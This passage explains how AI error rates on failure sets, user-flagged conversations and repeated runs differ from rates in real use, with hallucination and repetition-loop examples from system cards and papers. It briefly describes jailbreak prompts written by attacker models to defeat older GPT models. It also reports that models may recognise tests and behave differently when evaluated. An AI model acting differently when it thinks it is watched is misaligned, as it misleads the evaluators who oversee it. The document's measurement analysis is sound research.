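OpenAI found major errors in 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, while Ren and colleagues found errors in 31.4% of answers, although both started from real conversations. The age of the models probably explains much of the gap. AuthenHallu includes 25 models from 2023. Vicuna-13B, a small model, produced almost 46% of the 400 dialogues, and GPT-4 produced only five. These chatbots also answered without web browsing, which OpenAI's models had.

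Definitions of error also differ. Of the 251 hallucinations, 157 contradicted known facts, 85 did not match what the user had asked, and nine were inconsistent with the rest of the conversation. In one example, a user asks how to make amphetamine and the model describes the drug instead. Ren and colleagues count this as a hallucination because the answer does not address the request, even if the description is accurate.

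Counting only factual errors lowers the rate from 31.4% to 19.6%, slightly below the 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses that had a major error in OpenAI's measurement. This doesn't show that the 2023 models were as reliable as GPT-4o, because OpenAI's figure leaves out minor errors and its grader, which could search the web, tended to find more errors than people did. If the same grader had checked the AuthenHallu answers, it might well have found more than 157 factual errors.

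The choice of dialogues probably widened the gap. Ren and colleagues removed the clusters that were mainly stories or code, while OpenAI lists writing and coding among ChatGPT's most common uses. A poem contains few factual claims that could be wrong, so if OpenAI's prompts included many requests for such writing, they would have lowered its response-level rates.

Because all these conditions differed between the two results, nobody can tell how much each contributed to the gap. Researchers could separate most of the effects by running a current model on AuthenHallu's questions, with and without browsing, and grading the answers by both definitions.

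### What samples of real use leave out

A company can't study conversations that its users have not agreed to share. If people with confidential or sensitive questions are more likely to refuse, the sample will contain too few of those questions, and collecting a larger sample won't correct this. Companies also usually filter personal details out of the conversations they may study. Ren and colleagues discarded dialogues with redacted names, which presumably removed many questions about people.

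Privacy filters can also make correct responses look like errors. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports an apparent increase in fabricated facts on representative prompts, but suspects that removing identifying details caused some false alarms. This could happen if the filter deletes a detail from the user's message and the grader then mistakes the model's use of that detail for a fabrication.

Outsiders can't verify some claims. A grader with web access can look up when a company was founded, but not what a user's manager promised at a meeting. Suppose a grader can check 700 of the 1,000 claims in a sample and finds that 35 are wrong. The error rate among the checkable claims is 5%. Counting the other 300 as right would lower the rate to 3.5% of all claims, and counting them as wrong would raise it to 33.5%. The tester should report the 5% rate together with the share of claims that the grader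 could not check.

Any sample also goes out of date. Users bring new questions, partly because a better model encourages them to try harder ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) notes that its estimates for disallowed content and deception reflect one point in time, and that both the traffic and the company's methods of processing it change. The methods changed so much between the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards that OpenAI could not properly check its earlier forecasts against what happened after release.

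Cost becomes the main obstacle once errors are rare. For *n* independent responses with a true error rate *r*, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

To measure a rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a tester needs about 9,500 responses. Checking them by hand, at ten minutes each, would take almost 1,600 hours. Collecting 100 harassment violations at OpenAI's forecast rate of 8.6 per 100,000 would take about 1.2 million turns, which is practical only with an automated grader. OpenAI cautions that such a grader's labels may be imprecise for behaviour this rare. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000, its false alarms would outnumber the real violations.

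## Why do the two rates diverge?

The error rate on a failure set can be ten or fifty times the workload rate, even if the same visitors asked all the questions, the same chatbot answers them and the same grader checks the answers. The chatbot is most likely to fail on hard questions, so these make up a much larger share of the staff's folder than of the traffic.

### How keeping failures raises the rate

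Suppose visitors ask the library's chatbot 10,000 questions, and it answers each one once. The per-input failure probability *p* is 0.1% for 9,000 easy questions and 9.1% for the other 1,000, which are hard. The staff can expect 9 wrong answers to easy questions and 91 to hard ones, for a total of 100 and a workload rate of 1%.

They put those 100 questions in the folder and ask the chatbot each one again. Hard questions were 10% of the traffic but are 91% of the folder. The expected number of wrong answers is 9 × 0.001 + 91 × 0.091, or about 8.3. The chatbot hasn't changed, but its error rate is 1% on the traffic and 8.3% on the folder.

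The general rule follows from the same steps. A question enters the folder with probability *p*, and a fresh run on it then fails with probability *p* again, so the chance of both is *p*². Write E[ ] for the average over all the questions visitors ask. The share of questions that enter the folder is E[*p*], and the share that enter and then fail again is E[*p*²]. Dividing one by the other gives

expected failure rate on a fresh run = E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = μ + σ²/μ,

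where μ is the workload rate and σ² is the variance of *p*, a measure of how much *p* differs from question to question. The last step uses the fact that the variance equals E[*p*²] − μ². In the example, σ² is 0.000729, and 0.01 + 0.000729/0.01 gives 8.3% again.

A variance can't be negative, so the mining model's expected rate on its own failures is never below its workload rate. The two rates are equal only if every question has the same *p*. If some questions always fail and the rest never do, the rate on the failure set is 100%, however low the workload rate is.

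### Three workloads with the same error rate

The size of the gap depends on how concentrated the failures are. If *p* follows a beta distribution (a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters *a* and *b*, its mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The expected rate on the failure set is then (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1). All three workloads below have an error rate of 1%.

| Workload | How *p* varies | Questions with *p* below 0.1% | Rate on the failure set |
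|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1% for every question | none | 1% |
| uneven | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 66% | 1.1/11 = 10% |
| very uneven | Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 93% | 1.01/2 = 50.5% |

Visitors as a group would get one wrong answer in a hundred from each of these chatbots, but the three differ greatly for the staff. In the even workload, every question has the same *p*, so the folder is a list of questions on which the chatbot happened to fail. In the very uneven workload, about 0.7% of the questions have a *p* above one half, and fixing the chatbot's answers to them would remove about half of all the errors.

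A stricter filter also raises the rate on the questions it keeps. If the staff of the library with the uneven workload kept only questions that the chatbot failed three times in a row, the expected rate on the next run would be 24% instead of 10%. If they asked each question four times and kept those with at least one failure, a loose filter like SimpleQA's, the rate would be 9%.

In real workloads, *p* probably varies considerably from question to question. OpenAI's researchers report that DeepSeek-V3 got a simple counting question wrong in all ten independent trials, so its *p* on that question must be high. The same model presumably answers many other questions almost without error. Measuring how much *p* varies in a given workload requires running the same questions many times.

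### Regression to the mean

The staff filled the folder with questions the chatbot had just failed, so its error rate on those original answers was 100%. If the unchanged chatbot answers the same 100 questions again, its expected error rate in the uneven workload is 10%, so it should get about 90 of them right.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and the luck is unlikely to repeat. If the staff had edited the chatbot's instructions between the two runs, they would probably have credited the edit with fixing 90 questions. They can avoid this mistake by running the old version again alongside the new one. If the old version gets 10 questions wrong this time and the new one gets 9 wrong, the edit made little difference.

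The share of questions that recover by chance also depends on how concentrated the failures are. After a useless edit, only about half would recover in the very uneven workload, but 99 out of 100 would recover in the even workload, making the edit look almost perfect.

The same mistake is easy to make with collections of user-flagged conversations, because each one starts from an answer that a user reported as wrong. If a company compared a new model's fresh answers with those recorded answers, it would find an improvement even if the two models were identical. OpenAI appears to avoid this, since it takes comparison values for older models from their latest versions. But running both models again doesn't make the comparison fair if the failures came from one of them.

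### Why the mining model looks worse than its rivals

Suppose the library is considering a rival chatbot, whose failure probability on each question is *q*. On the folder of the current chatbot's failures, the rival's expected failure rate is

E[*pq*] / E[*p*] = E[*q*] + Cov(*p*, *q*) / E[*p*].

The covariance Cov(*p*, *q*) is positive if the two chatbots tend to fail on the same questions and zero if they don't.

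Suppose that, in the uneven workload, the rival also fails on 1% of visitors' questions, but independently of the current chatbot. The covariance is zero, so the rival gets 1% of the folder wrong, while the current chatbot gets 10% wrong. The rival seems to make 90% fewer errors, but visitors would get just as many wrong answers as before. If the staff had filled the folder with the rival's failures instead, and these were equally concentrated, the current chatbot would seem to make 90% fewer errors.

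A worse model can still score better in this comparison. If a rival failed on 3% of the workload, independently of the current chatbot's failures, it would also get 3% of the folder wrong. It would then look 70% better than the current chatbot while giving visitors three times as many wrong answers.

The bias shrinks if the two chatbots tend to fail on the same questions. If the rival's failure probabilities are as spread out as the current chatbot's, and the correlation between the two is *r*, the rival's rate on the folder is 1% + 9% × *r*, or 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is 1, both chatbots have the same *p* on every question and both score 10%, so the comparison correctly shows no difference.

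If the new model reduces *p* by the same proportion on every question, the hallucination rate falls by that proportion on both the folder and the workload. A model that halves every *p* scores 5% on the folder instead of 10%, and its workload rate falls from 1% to 0.5%. But developers often fix some kinds of error and leave others alone, and then the two rates can fall by very different percentages.

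The staff could make the comparison fairer by running both chatbots on the same sample of questions and pooling the failures, counting a question twice if both fail on it. Two equally uneven but independent chatbots with a workload rate of 1% would then each score 5.5%. But this method still penalizes a chatbot for concentrated failures. If the rival had a *p* of 1% on every question, it would score 1% on the pooled set and the current chatbot would score 5.5%, even though both would give visitors the same number of wrong answers.

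### How much do models share their failures?

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how a model performs on a failure set that was built using it. They used four datasets and 18 language models from before ChatGPT. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and removed the questions those classifiers answered easily. They then tested all 18 models, separately trained for the task, on the remaining questions.

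Much of the difficulty was shared across models. On one dataset, where a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But filtering also hurt the model used for filtering more than it hurt the others. When Phang and colleagues filtered with one model and then tested another built on the same base, the tested model never rose in the ranking. It fell several places in almost every case, except among the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

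Phang and colleagues found the same bias in ANLI, a dataset for which people wrote questions that a particular model would get wrong. In the last two rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large, and it later scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds. It did well on ordinary questions of the same kind, but scored so low on these because the writers had picked questions it would miss. Phang and colleagues advise testers not to measure a set's difficulty with the model they used to build it. They also suggest that filtering with several different models might reduce the bias, but they did not test this.

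In two of the datasets, filtering with stronger models also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed about the right answer. Some of these questions may have a wrong reference answer, and such questions are especially likely to end up in a failure set. Suppose that 30 of the 10,000 questions in the uneven workload have faulty reference answers, so that the grader always marks the chatbot wrong on them. The folder would then contain about 130 questions, and 23% of them would have faulty reference answers, compared with 0.3% of the traffic. On a fresh run the chatbot would appear to fail on about 40 questions in the folder, but only 10 of those failures would be real errors.

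*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence on shared errors. It compares the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to about 14,000. When two models in the larger group both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the smaller group, the rates were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

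Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had got wrong, so their agreement rate doesn't show how often one model gets a question wrong when the other does, which is the overlap that matters for a failure set. The rate does suggest that models often make mistakes for the same reasons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and models from Anthropic, on 46 difficult science questions. There were six questions that all four models got wrong. Shared misconceptions could explain this, but so could flaws in the questions.

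Two models therefore probably share some of their failures but not all. The model used to collect the failures is at a disadvantage, though usually a smaller one than in the example with independent failures, and closely related models may share part of it. This matters for product announcements because a company usually compares its new model with its own older ones, whose failures it has had time to collect.

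### New models on old models' failures

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. One of its tests uses jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving dangerous help. OpenAI instructed other models to write jailbreaks that would defeat its past GPT models, so it says those models' low scores are expected and don't represent how they perform in real traffic.

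On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the time and Astra 97.3%. On cybersecurity prompts, the rates were 59.0% and 91.5%. At least three things could have contributed to these gaps: Astra may be more robust in general, OpenAI had trained it against one of the sources of the prompts, and the prompts targeted its predecessors. OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacker that it had not used in training, which helps to separate the first two explanations. The third remains possible because that attacker also targeted older models.

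The older models can't safely be ranked against each other on this test either. GPT-5.5 refused 11.5% of the high-risk biology prompts, about twice as many as its successor GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol may be easier to trick, or the attackers may have practised more on Sol. OpenAI doesn't say how many prompts targeted each model.

A fairer test lets the attacker adapt to each model. OpenAI also ran a test of this kind, over several turns of conversation, and Astra again did better than earlier models, so at least part of its improvement is real.

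OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains a similar hint about hallucinations. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol made slightly fewer errors overall but repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. Selection would produce this pattern, because the conversations were chosen for their flagged errors. Training on flagged errors would also produce it, so the result doesn't show which one caused it.

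### One update measured both ways

Researchers rarely measure the same change on both a failure set and real traffic. OpenAI published both measurements in October 2025, after it updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in distress. They cover unsafe or unhelpful replies, not hallucinations, but the same statistical reasoning applies. The middle columns are calculated from the compliance scores in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

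| Topic | Undesired replies on difficult test cases | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| psychosis, mania and similar | 73% before, 8% after | 89% | 65% |
| emotional reliance on AI | 50% before, 3% after | 94% | about 80% |
| self-harm and suicide | 23% before, 9% after | 61% | 65% |

On the first two topics, the test shows a larger improvement than the traffic does. The difference is clearer in the share of undesired replies that remained after the update. For psychosis and mania, that share was 11% on the test and 35% in real traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built new test sets for these two topics around cases that its existing models handled badly. This would put the older version at a disadvantage, as the formula predicts.

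Selection may not be the only reason. OpenAI could have trained the update on cases like those in the tests. It also warns that such conversations are so rare in real traffic that small changes in method can greatly affect the estimates. On self-harm and suicide, the two reductions are about the same, so a difficult test set doesn't always exaggerate progress.

OpenAI also asked mental health experts to judge replies to difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The experts found 39% fewer undesired replies from the newer model than from GPT-4o. The three figures for this topic are therefore 89%, 65% and 39%, although the last uses an older model as its baseline.

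A difficult test can also show a decline that doesn't appear in ordinary use. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced its default ChatGPT model with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model on real users. The simulated users were deliberately difficult, and situations like theirs may be too rare in real traffic for a change to show up. OpenAI said it would investigate the discrepancy.

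### Causes other than selection

The rates can differ even if nobody selects questions by whether a model failed on them, often because the mix of topics is different. For example, the library sample deliberately took half its questions from local history. Correcting for this lowered its error rate from 4.6% to about 1.9%.

The mix of prompts can also change the size of an improvement. OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Luna, its smaller new model in August, with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. Luna's factual error rate was over 60% lower on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, but only about 30% lower on prompts from fact-heavy conversations and on user-flagged failures. A single figure for Luna's improvement would therefore depend on how many prompts came from each set. The mix would hardly change the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, because its error rate fell by about 60% on all three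 sets.

Testers sometimes switch off tools that users normally have. OpenAI's Astra card describes a test in which the model gets a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool doesn't work. The model fails if its final answer doesn't mention this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. How much this matters in ordinary use depends on how often search breaks down. If a model failed to mention the problem 20% of the time and search broke down on one request in 1,000, these failures would affect only 0.02% of requests.

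A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test, and OpenAI has found more signs of such recognition in simulated tasks than in real traffic. A chatbot might answer "I don't know" when a question looks like part of an exam, but guess when a visitor asks the same thing in a hurried message full of typos. Its error rate would then be lower on the test than in use. This effect can work against the selection effect, so a failure set can even understate how often a model fails when real people ask the questions in that set.

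Finally, one rate may be calculated per claim and the other per response. This makes a large difference in OpenAI's results for GPT-5.5, which also show how hard it can be to reconcile results from a failure set with those from a sample of real use.

### The case of GPT-5.5

In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that GPT-5.5's responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes this difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response.

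GPT-5.5's claims could literally be 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's only if GPT-5.4 got at most 81% of its claims right. If GPT-5.4 had got 90% right, GPT-5.5 would have got 111% right. OpenAI more likely meant that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be wrong, which is how it had phrased the equivalent result for GPT-5.4.

On that reading, a modest increase in the number of claims is enough to explain the gap. As an example with invented numbers, suppose GPT-5.4 made eight claims per response, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong. About 57.0% of its responses would contain an error (1 − 0.9⁸). If GPT-5.5 made ten claims, each with a 7.7% chance of being wrong, the figure would be 55.1% (1 − 0.923¹⁰), which is 3% lower. When error rates are low, GPT-5.5 would need to make about a quarter more claims per response to turn a 23% improvement per claim into a 3%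 improvement per response.

Both figures are useful, but to different readers. Someone who looks up one fact in an answer is less likely than before to find a wrong one, but someone who copies the whole answer into a report is almost as likely as before to copy an error, though the report will also contain more correct information.

OpenAI doesn't say how many of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.4. If many did, GPT-5.4 was at a disadvantage, and some of the improvement may come from selection. If most came from much older models, this bias would be smaller.

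On representative prompts, by contrast, fabricated facts appeared to increase over GPT-5.4. The false alarms OpenAI suspects could explain this increase only if they affected the two models differently, which OpenAI thinks may have happened. False alarms that were equally common for both models would raise both rates without creating a difference between them.

Other explanations are possible. A model that makes a quarter more claims has more opportunities to invent something, so the share of its responses with a fabrication could rise even if each claim had become more reliable. The two tests also measured different things. OpenAI counted fabricated facts as a form of deception, and says in the GPT-5.6 card that it judges such behaviour from the model's written reasoning. An honest mistake would count as an error on the flagged conversations but might not count as a fabrication, so GPT-5.5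 could have made fewer mistakes and more fabrications.

OpenAI promised to investigate, but the GPT-5.6 card in July did not establish whether the increase was real, partly because changes in method prevented a fair check of the earlier estimates. OpenAI also said in the card that fabricated facts were very rare overall and that the model it uses to detect them is less precise for this category. To verify the increase, reviewers would need to read the flagged responses from both models alongside the original conversations, with identifying details intact.

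## What do repeated runs and degeneration rates reveal?

Every question in the library's folder is there because the chatbot once answered it wrongly. From that one run, the staff can't tell whether the chatbot always gets the question wrong or gets it wrong one time in ten. If it always fails, the error probably has a cause the staff can find, such as an outdated page about holiday closures. If it fails one time in ten, a librarian who retries the question will probably see a correct answer and may dismiss the complaint.

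Repeated runs soon show whether a question always fails or fails only occasionally. A question that always fails will fail all ten of ten runs. One with a failure probability *p* of 0.1 has about a one in ten billion chance of doing that, and a 93% chance of failing no more than twice.

Ten runs are much less useful for distinguishing a rare failure from none at all. If the chatbot fails a question one time in ten, it has a 35% chance of completing all ten runs without an error. A single failure in ten runs gives a 95% confidence interval for *p* of about 0.003 to 0.45. Even the 100 runs on the Easter Monday question, with their 30 failures, only place *p* between roughly 0.21 and 0.39.

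### What more runs add

Asking each question once also can't show how errors are spread across a workload. The three chatbots with a 1% error rate had failures that were even, uneven and very uneven across questions. If a tester asks each chatbot 5,000 different questions once, she should still expect about 50 errors from each, because a question picked at random has a 1% chance of failing in all three workloads.

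Running each question twice helps distinguish the three workloads. The share of questions that fail both times is E[*p*²], which is 0.01% in the even workload, 0.1% in the uneven one and about 0.5% in the very uneven one. Of her 5,000 questions, she should expect about 0.5, 5 and 25 to fail twice. E[*p*²] also determines how badly a chatbot does on its own past failures, so she can use a random sample to predict the gap between that failure rate and the one in ordinary use, without building a failure set.

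With ten runs per question, the differences are easier to see.

| Workload | Average failure rate | At least one failure in ten runs | Ten failures in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 1% | 9.6% | practically never |
| uneven | 1% | 7.0% | 1 question in 7 million |
| very uneven | 1% | 2.9% | 1 question in 1,000 |

Ten runs on each of 1,000 questions produce about 100 failures in every workload. These failures come from about 96 different questions in the even workload but only 29 in the very uneven one, where those questions fail 3.5 times each on average.

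Some real failures are even more concentrated. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 models for eight factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of a TV series, and ran each request eight times. With its reasoning mode off, the smallest model got stuck repeating itself in 7 of the 64 runs, or 11%. All seven failures came from the eight runs of the constellations request. A tester who ran each request once would most likely have seen one failure in eight, and could not have known that the same request would fail almost every time. The researchers included several of the requests because they trigger this failure, so the 11% is not a rate for ordinary use.

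Repeated runs also show the library's staff which questions in their folder keep failing, so they can start with those. If they ask each question ten more times, about 90% of the questions will produce no further failures in the even workload, 47% in the uneven one and 9% in the very uneven one.

### Average, any failure, every failure

The average failure rate is useful to someone who wants to know how many errors a system makes in total. If each of the library's visitors asks a question once and acts on the answer, the average rate is the share of answers that will mislead somebody.

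The share of inputs that fail at least once in *k* runs is useful when even one failure is too many. A bank that sends the same instructions to a model every night needs to know whether the model will fail on any night. A safety tester needs to know whether a prompt will ever cause a failure, because an attacker can retry it until it does. The share is hard to interpret without *k*, because it grows with the number of runs. At 100 runs per question, it would be 63%, 22% and 5% in the three workloads.

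The share of inputs that fail in all *k* runs is useful to someone who can recognize a failure and try again. If a system makes up to three attempts, all three fail on 0.0001% of inputs in the even workload, 0.02% in the uneven one and 0.34% in the very uneven one. Retrying removes almost all failures in the even workload but only two thirds of those in the very uneven one, because the same few inputs fail repeatedly.

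A developer who counted a question as failed only if all ten runs failed would understate the error rate, reporting 0.1% for the very uneven workload and practically zero for the other two. Visitors would still get a wrong answer 1% of the time, because each visitor gets only one answer and the chatbot can't detect which answers are wrong.

Comparing runs can expose some errors without an answer key. When OpenAI's researchers got three different titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, they could have known that at least two were wrong without knowing the real one. But the check misses consistent errors, such as a chatbot giving the same wrong closing time in all ten runs.

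### How an output gets stuck

Degeneration is much easier to recognize than a wrong fact. Once a model has written a phrase twice, a third copy becomes more likely, because repeated phrases are common in the lists, tables and forms it learned from. Each further copy makes the next more likely still. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes this process as self-reinforcing. The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and never reaches the token that would end the output, so it continues until it hits a length limit. In one of the paper's examples, a model copying out a table of antibiotic tests starts alternating between the numbers 1 and 2 and continues for line after line.

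Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, separate the chance of entering such a loop from the chance of staying in it. Let *E* be the probability that an output enters a loop, *s* the highest probability of staying in it at any one step, and *L* the number of consecutive steps that it takes to count as degeneration. If an output enters a loop at most once, then

probability of degeneration ≤ *E* × *s*ᴸ.

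If 5% of outputs enter a loop and degeneration means staying there for 200 steps, at most 4.1% of outputs degenerate when *s* is 0.999, and at most 0.7% when *s* is 0.99. This small drop in *s* cuts the limit to about a sixth because the effect compounds over 200 steps, while halving *E* would only halve it.

The chance of staying in a loop depends partly on how the software picks tokens. A common method, top-*p* sampling (this *p* is not the failure probability), keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities reach a set total, often 90%, and discards the rest. If the repeated token alone has a probability of 92%, it is the only token kept, so the output can't leave the loop at that step, even though the model gave other tokens a combined 8% chance.

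Whether a text enters a loop can depend on very few tokens. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with a Llama model and found where the repetition began in each degenerate one. They replaced the first two tokens at that point with likely alternatives and let the model continue. With top-*p* sampling, the degeneration rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. Some of that drop may be luck, because any new continuation gives a failed text another chance. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, the rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8%. The replaced tokens must have caused this second drop, because rerunning an unchanged text would give the same output.

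This sensitivity also explains why the same input can lead to degenerate output in some runs and not in others. Two runs may differ by a single token just before the loop would begin, and only one of them enters it.

### Why count degeneration

A reader can see that a page of text ends in 300 copies of the same line without knowing the right answer. Counting such outputs with a program takes almost no effort, so a tester can check thousands of runs. Counting hallucinations over the same runs would require a grader to check every claim.

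Degeneration rates can also reveal damage that other tests barely detect. Lee and colleagues shrank the Llama model by removing parts of it and then retrained it briefly, a common way to cut running costs. Degeneration under sampling rose from 5.9% to 12.4% or 15.4%, depending on which parts they removed. They warn that this can happen even when accuracy hardly changes. Cardoso and colleagues saw something similar when they compressed a small document-reading model by storing its numbers less precisely. Two compressed versions had similar quality scores, 0.912 and 0.903 out of 1, but one degenerated on 0.2% of pages and the other on 1.8%.

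Degeneration also wastes computing time. If a normal page takes 1,000 tokens and a degenerate one runs to a limit of 8,192, a degeneration rate of 1% adds about 7% to the number of tokens generated. Cardoso and colleagues estimated that processing three sets of documents would have taken 4%, 10% and 42% less time if the degenerate requests had been of average length. In the worst case, all the non-degenerate requests had finished almost three minutes before the end of a seven-minute job, and the machine spent the remaining time on degenerate ones.

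Other requests took 15% to 71% longer on average while a degenerate request was running, probably because they shared memory with it. Slow requests also have more time to overlap with a degenerate one, which may explain part of the difference.

### A rule for detecting it

Cardoso and colleagues count an output as degenerate if it reaches the length limit and contains repeated stretches of text. Both conditions are necessary because an output can reach the limit simply because the task is long, and a table full of zeros or a block of code can legitimately be repetitive.

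De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, show how often simpler rules fail. They collected ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from each of three open models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. A language model classified each response that reached the limit as looping or not, and people checked its labels on the test prompts. On the main test set of about 3,650 responses per model, between 3% and 9% degenerated.

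A rule that flagged every response that reached the limit necessarily caught all the degenerate ones, because De Negri and colleagues count a response as degenerate only if it loops until the limit. The rule also flagged 0.1% to 0.2% of healthy responses. For the model that degenerated least, that means about 7 false alarms and 116 real cases. But if only 0.2% of a model's responses degenerated, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would make about half of all flags wrong.

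A rule based only on repeated token sequences did worse. It caught 81% to 99% of the degenerate responses, depending on the model, and flagged 1.8% to 3.3% of the healthy ones. But it typically raised its first alarm fewer than 200 tokens after a loop began, while the length rule needed about 3,000 tokens or more. An operator could use it to stop loops early and save computing time, but should still count the stopped outputs as degenerate.

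Lazaridis and colleagues use a more precise test for repetition. It flags an output that ends with at least three consecutive copies of the same block of 5 to 40 tokens, or that has at least four consecutive lines that are identical once the numbering is removed. They compared the test with human judgements of 81 outputs. It caught 36 of the 44 that people considered repetitive and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 37. Four of the false alarms came from lines that were empty without their numbering and so counted as identical. Most of the eight misses were loops whose repeating block was longer than 40 tokens or varied slightly between copies. The researchers chose the 81 outputs partly by whether the test had flagged them, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary output.

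A workable rule combines these ideas:

- Flag an output if it reaches the length limit and meets either of Lazaridis and colleagues' two conditions, ignoring empty lines.
- Have a person read every flagged output, along with a random sample of the unflagged ones that reached the limit.

At a degeneration rate of 1%, 10,000 runs would produce about 100 real cases to read. The rule misses loops that end by themselves. The tester can count those separately by dropping the length condition.

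The tester should also report the length limit and how many outputs reached it. Lazaridis and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to avoid loops, then tested it on 400 prompts from a collection meant to reduce repetition. Two detectors found no loops in the 400 outputs, but 211 still ran to the limit without finishing. With longer limits, the larger Gemma models sometimes generated thousands of tokens of doubts and corrections about the same episode title. The wording kept changing, so the detector could miss the repetition, but the user still got no finished answer.

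### One page in 496

Cardoso and colleagues, at the company Dharma-AI, report some of the lowest degeneration rates in their field for their two DharmaOCR models, which turn images of documents into text. On a test of 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including printed, handwritten and legal documents, the larger model degenerated on two pages (0.40%) and the smaller one on one page (0.20%).

Preference training, which shows a model pairs of outputs and teaches it to favour the better one, reduced degeneration. Degenerate outputs were deliberately kept among the rejected examples. The table compares five models before and after this training, with page counts calculated from the published percentages.

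| Model | Degenerate pages before | After | Published reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 8 | 1 | 87.6% |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 80 | 20 | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 16 | 7 | 56.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5 | 3 | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8 | 5 | 37.3% |

The headline reduction of up to 87.6% is a drop from eight degenerate pages to one. If training had no effect, nine such pages would split at least this unevenly before and after training about 4% of the time. This reduction is also the largest of five, so luck probably contributed to it. The drop from 80 pages to 20 and the improvement in all five models are much stronger evidence that preference training works.

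Cardoso and colleagues don't state how many times they ran each model on each page. All but one of their rates correspond to a whole number of pages out of 496, which suggests one run per page. If so, nobody can tell whether the smaller model's output degenerates every time on the one page where it failed or did so by chance, or how many of the other 495 pages would fail on a second run.

Some of the paper's degeneration rates are inconsistent, which could come from separate runs with slightly different results or from a copying error. One table lists olmOCR-2-7B at 0.60% after preference training, and another lists it at 0.40%. The larger DharmaOCR model, a compressed version of this preference-trained model, is advertised at 0.40%, but the appendix lists three compressed versions at 0.60%, 1.21% and 1.61%. The paper also claims the lowest degeneration rates of all the systems it evaluated,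 but gives no rates for the eight commercial ones.

The missing runs matter to a company that processes documents because it can detect a loop and retry. A second attempt will usually fix a page that fails one time in ten, but a page that fails every time needs another model or a human reader. Retrying helps only if the software picks tokens partly at random, because greedy decoding would normally produce the same loop again.

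### Degeneration without hallucination

A low degeneration rate is weak evidence that the output is right. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-3B degenerated on only three of the 496 pages and had a quality score of 0.549. After ordinary training on correct transcriptions, it degenerated on 16 pages, but its score rose to 0.819.

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, found a model that degenerated but mostly stayed faithful to its source. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to summarize financial texts, and tested them on 160 synthetic inputs and 80 excerpts from real company reports. They report a count for 27 of the synthetic inputs, and on all 27 the version trained on 3,500 examples of financial writing repeated the same sentence pattern until it reached the length limit. It did so only occasionally on the real excerpts. Most of the repeated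 content, including the numbers, came from the input, so these outputs were useless as summaries but contained few false statements.

A version trained on only 1,000 examples of the same kind failed in the opposite way. It wrote fluent summaries and ended them normally, but 82.5% of them contained an invented sum of money. When an excerpt reported a 142% rise in data-centre revenue but no dollar amounts, its summary gave growth of 13% and revenue of 1.3 billion dollars.

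The longer-trained version seemed to hallucinate less, with invented sums in 64.6% of its summaries. Li and Liu warn that part of this improvement is illusory, because a model that repeats one sentence until it reaches the length limit has no room left to invent anything. A developer who looked only at the hallucination rate could mistake this repetition for an improvement.

Hallucinations and degenerate outputs therefore need separate counts. Suppose a model writes 100 summaries, of which 20 degenerate without stating anything false and 24 others contain a hallucination. The hallucination rate is 24% of all summaries but 30% of those that finished properly. A reader needs to know which figure the developer used, and that 20 of the 100 summaries were unusable because they degenerated.

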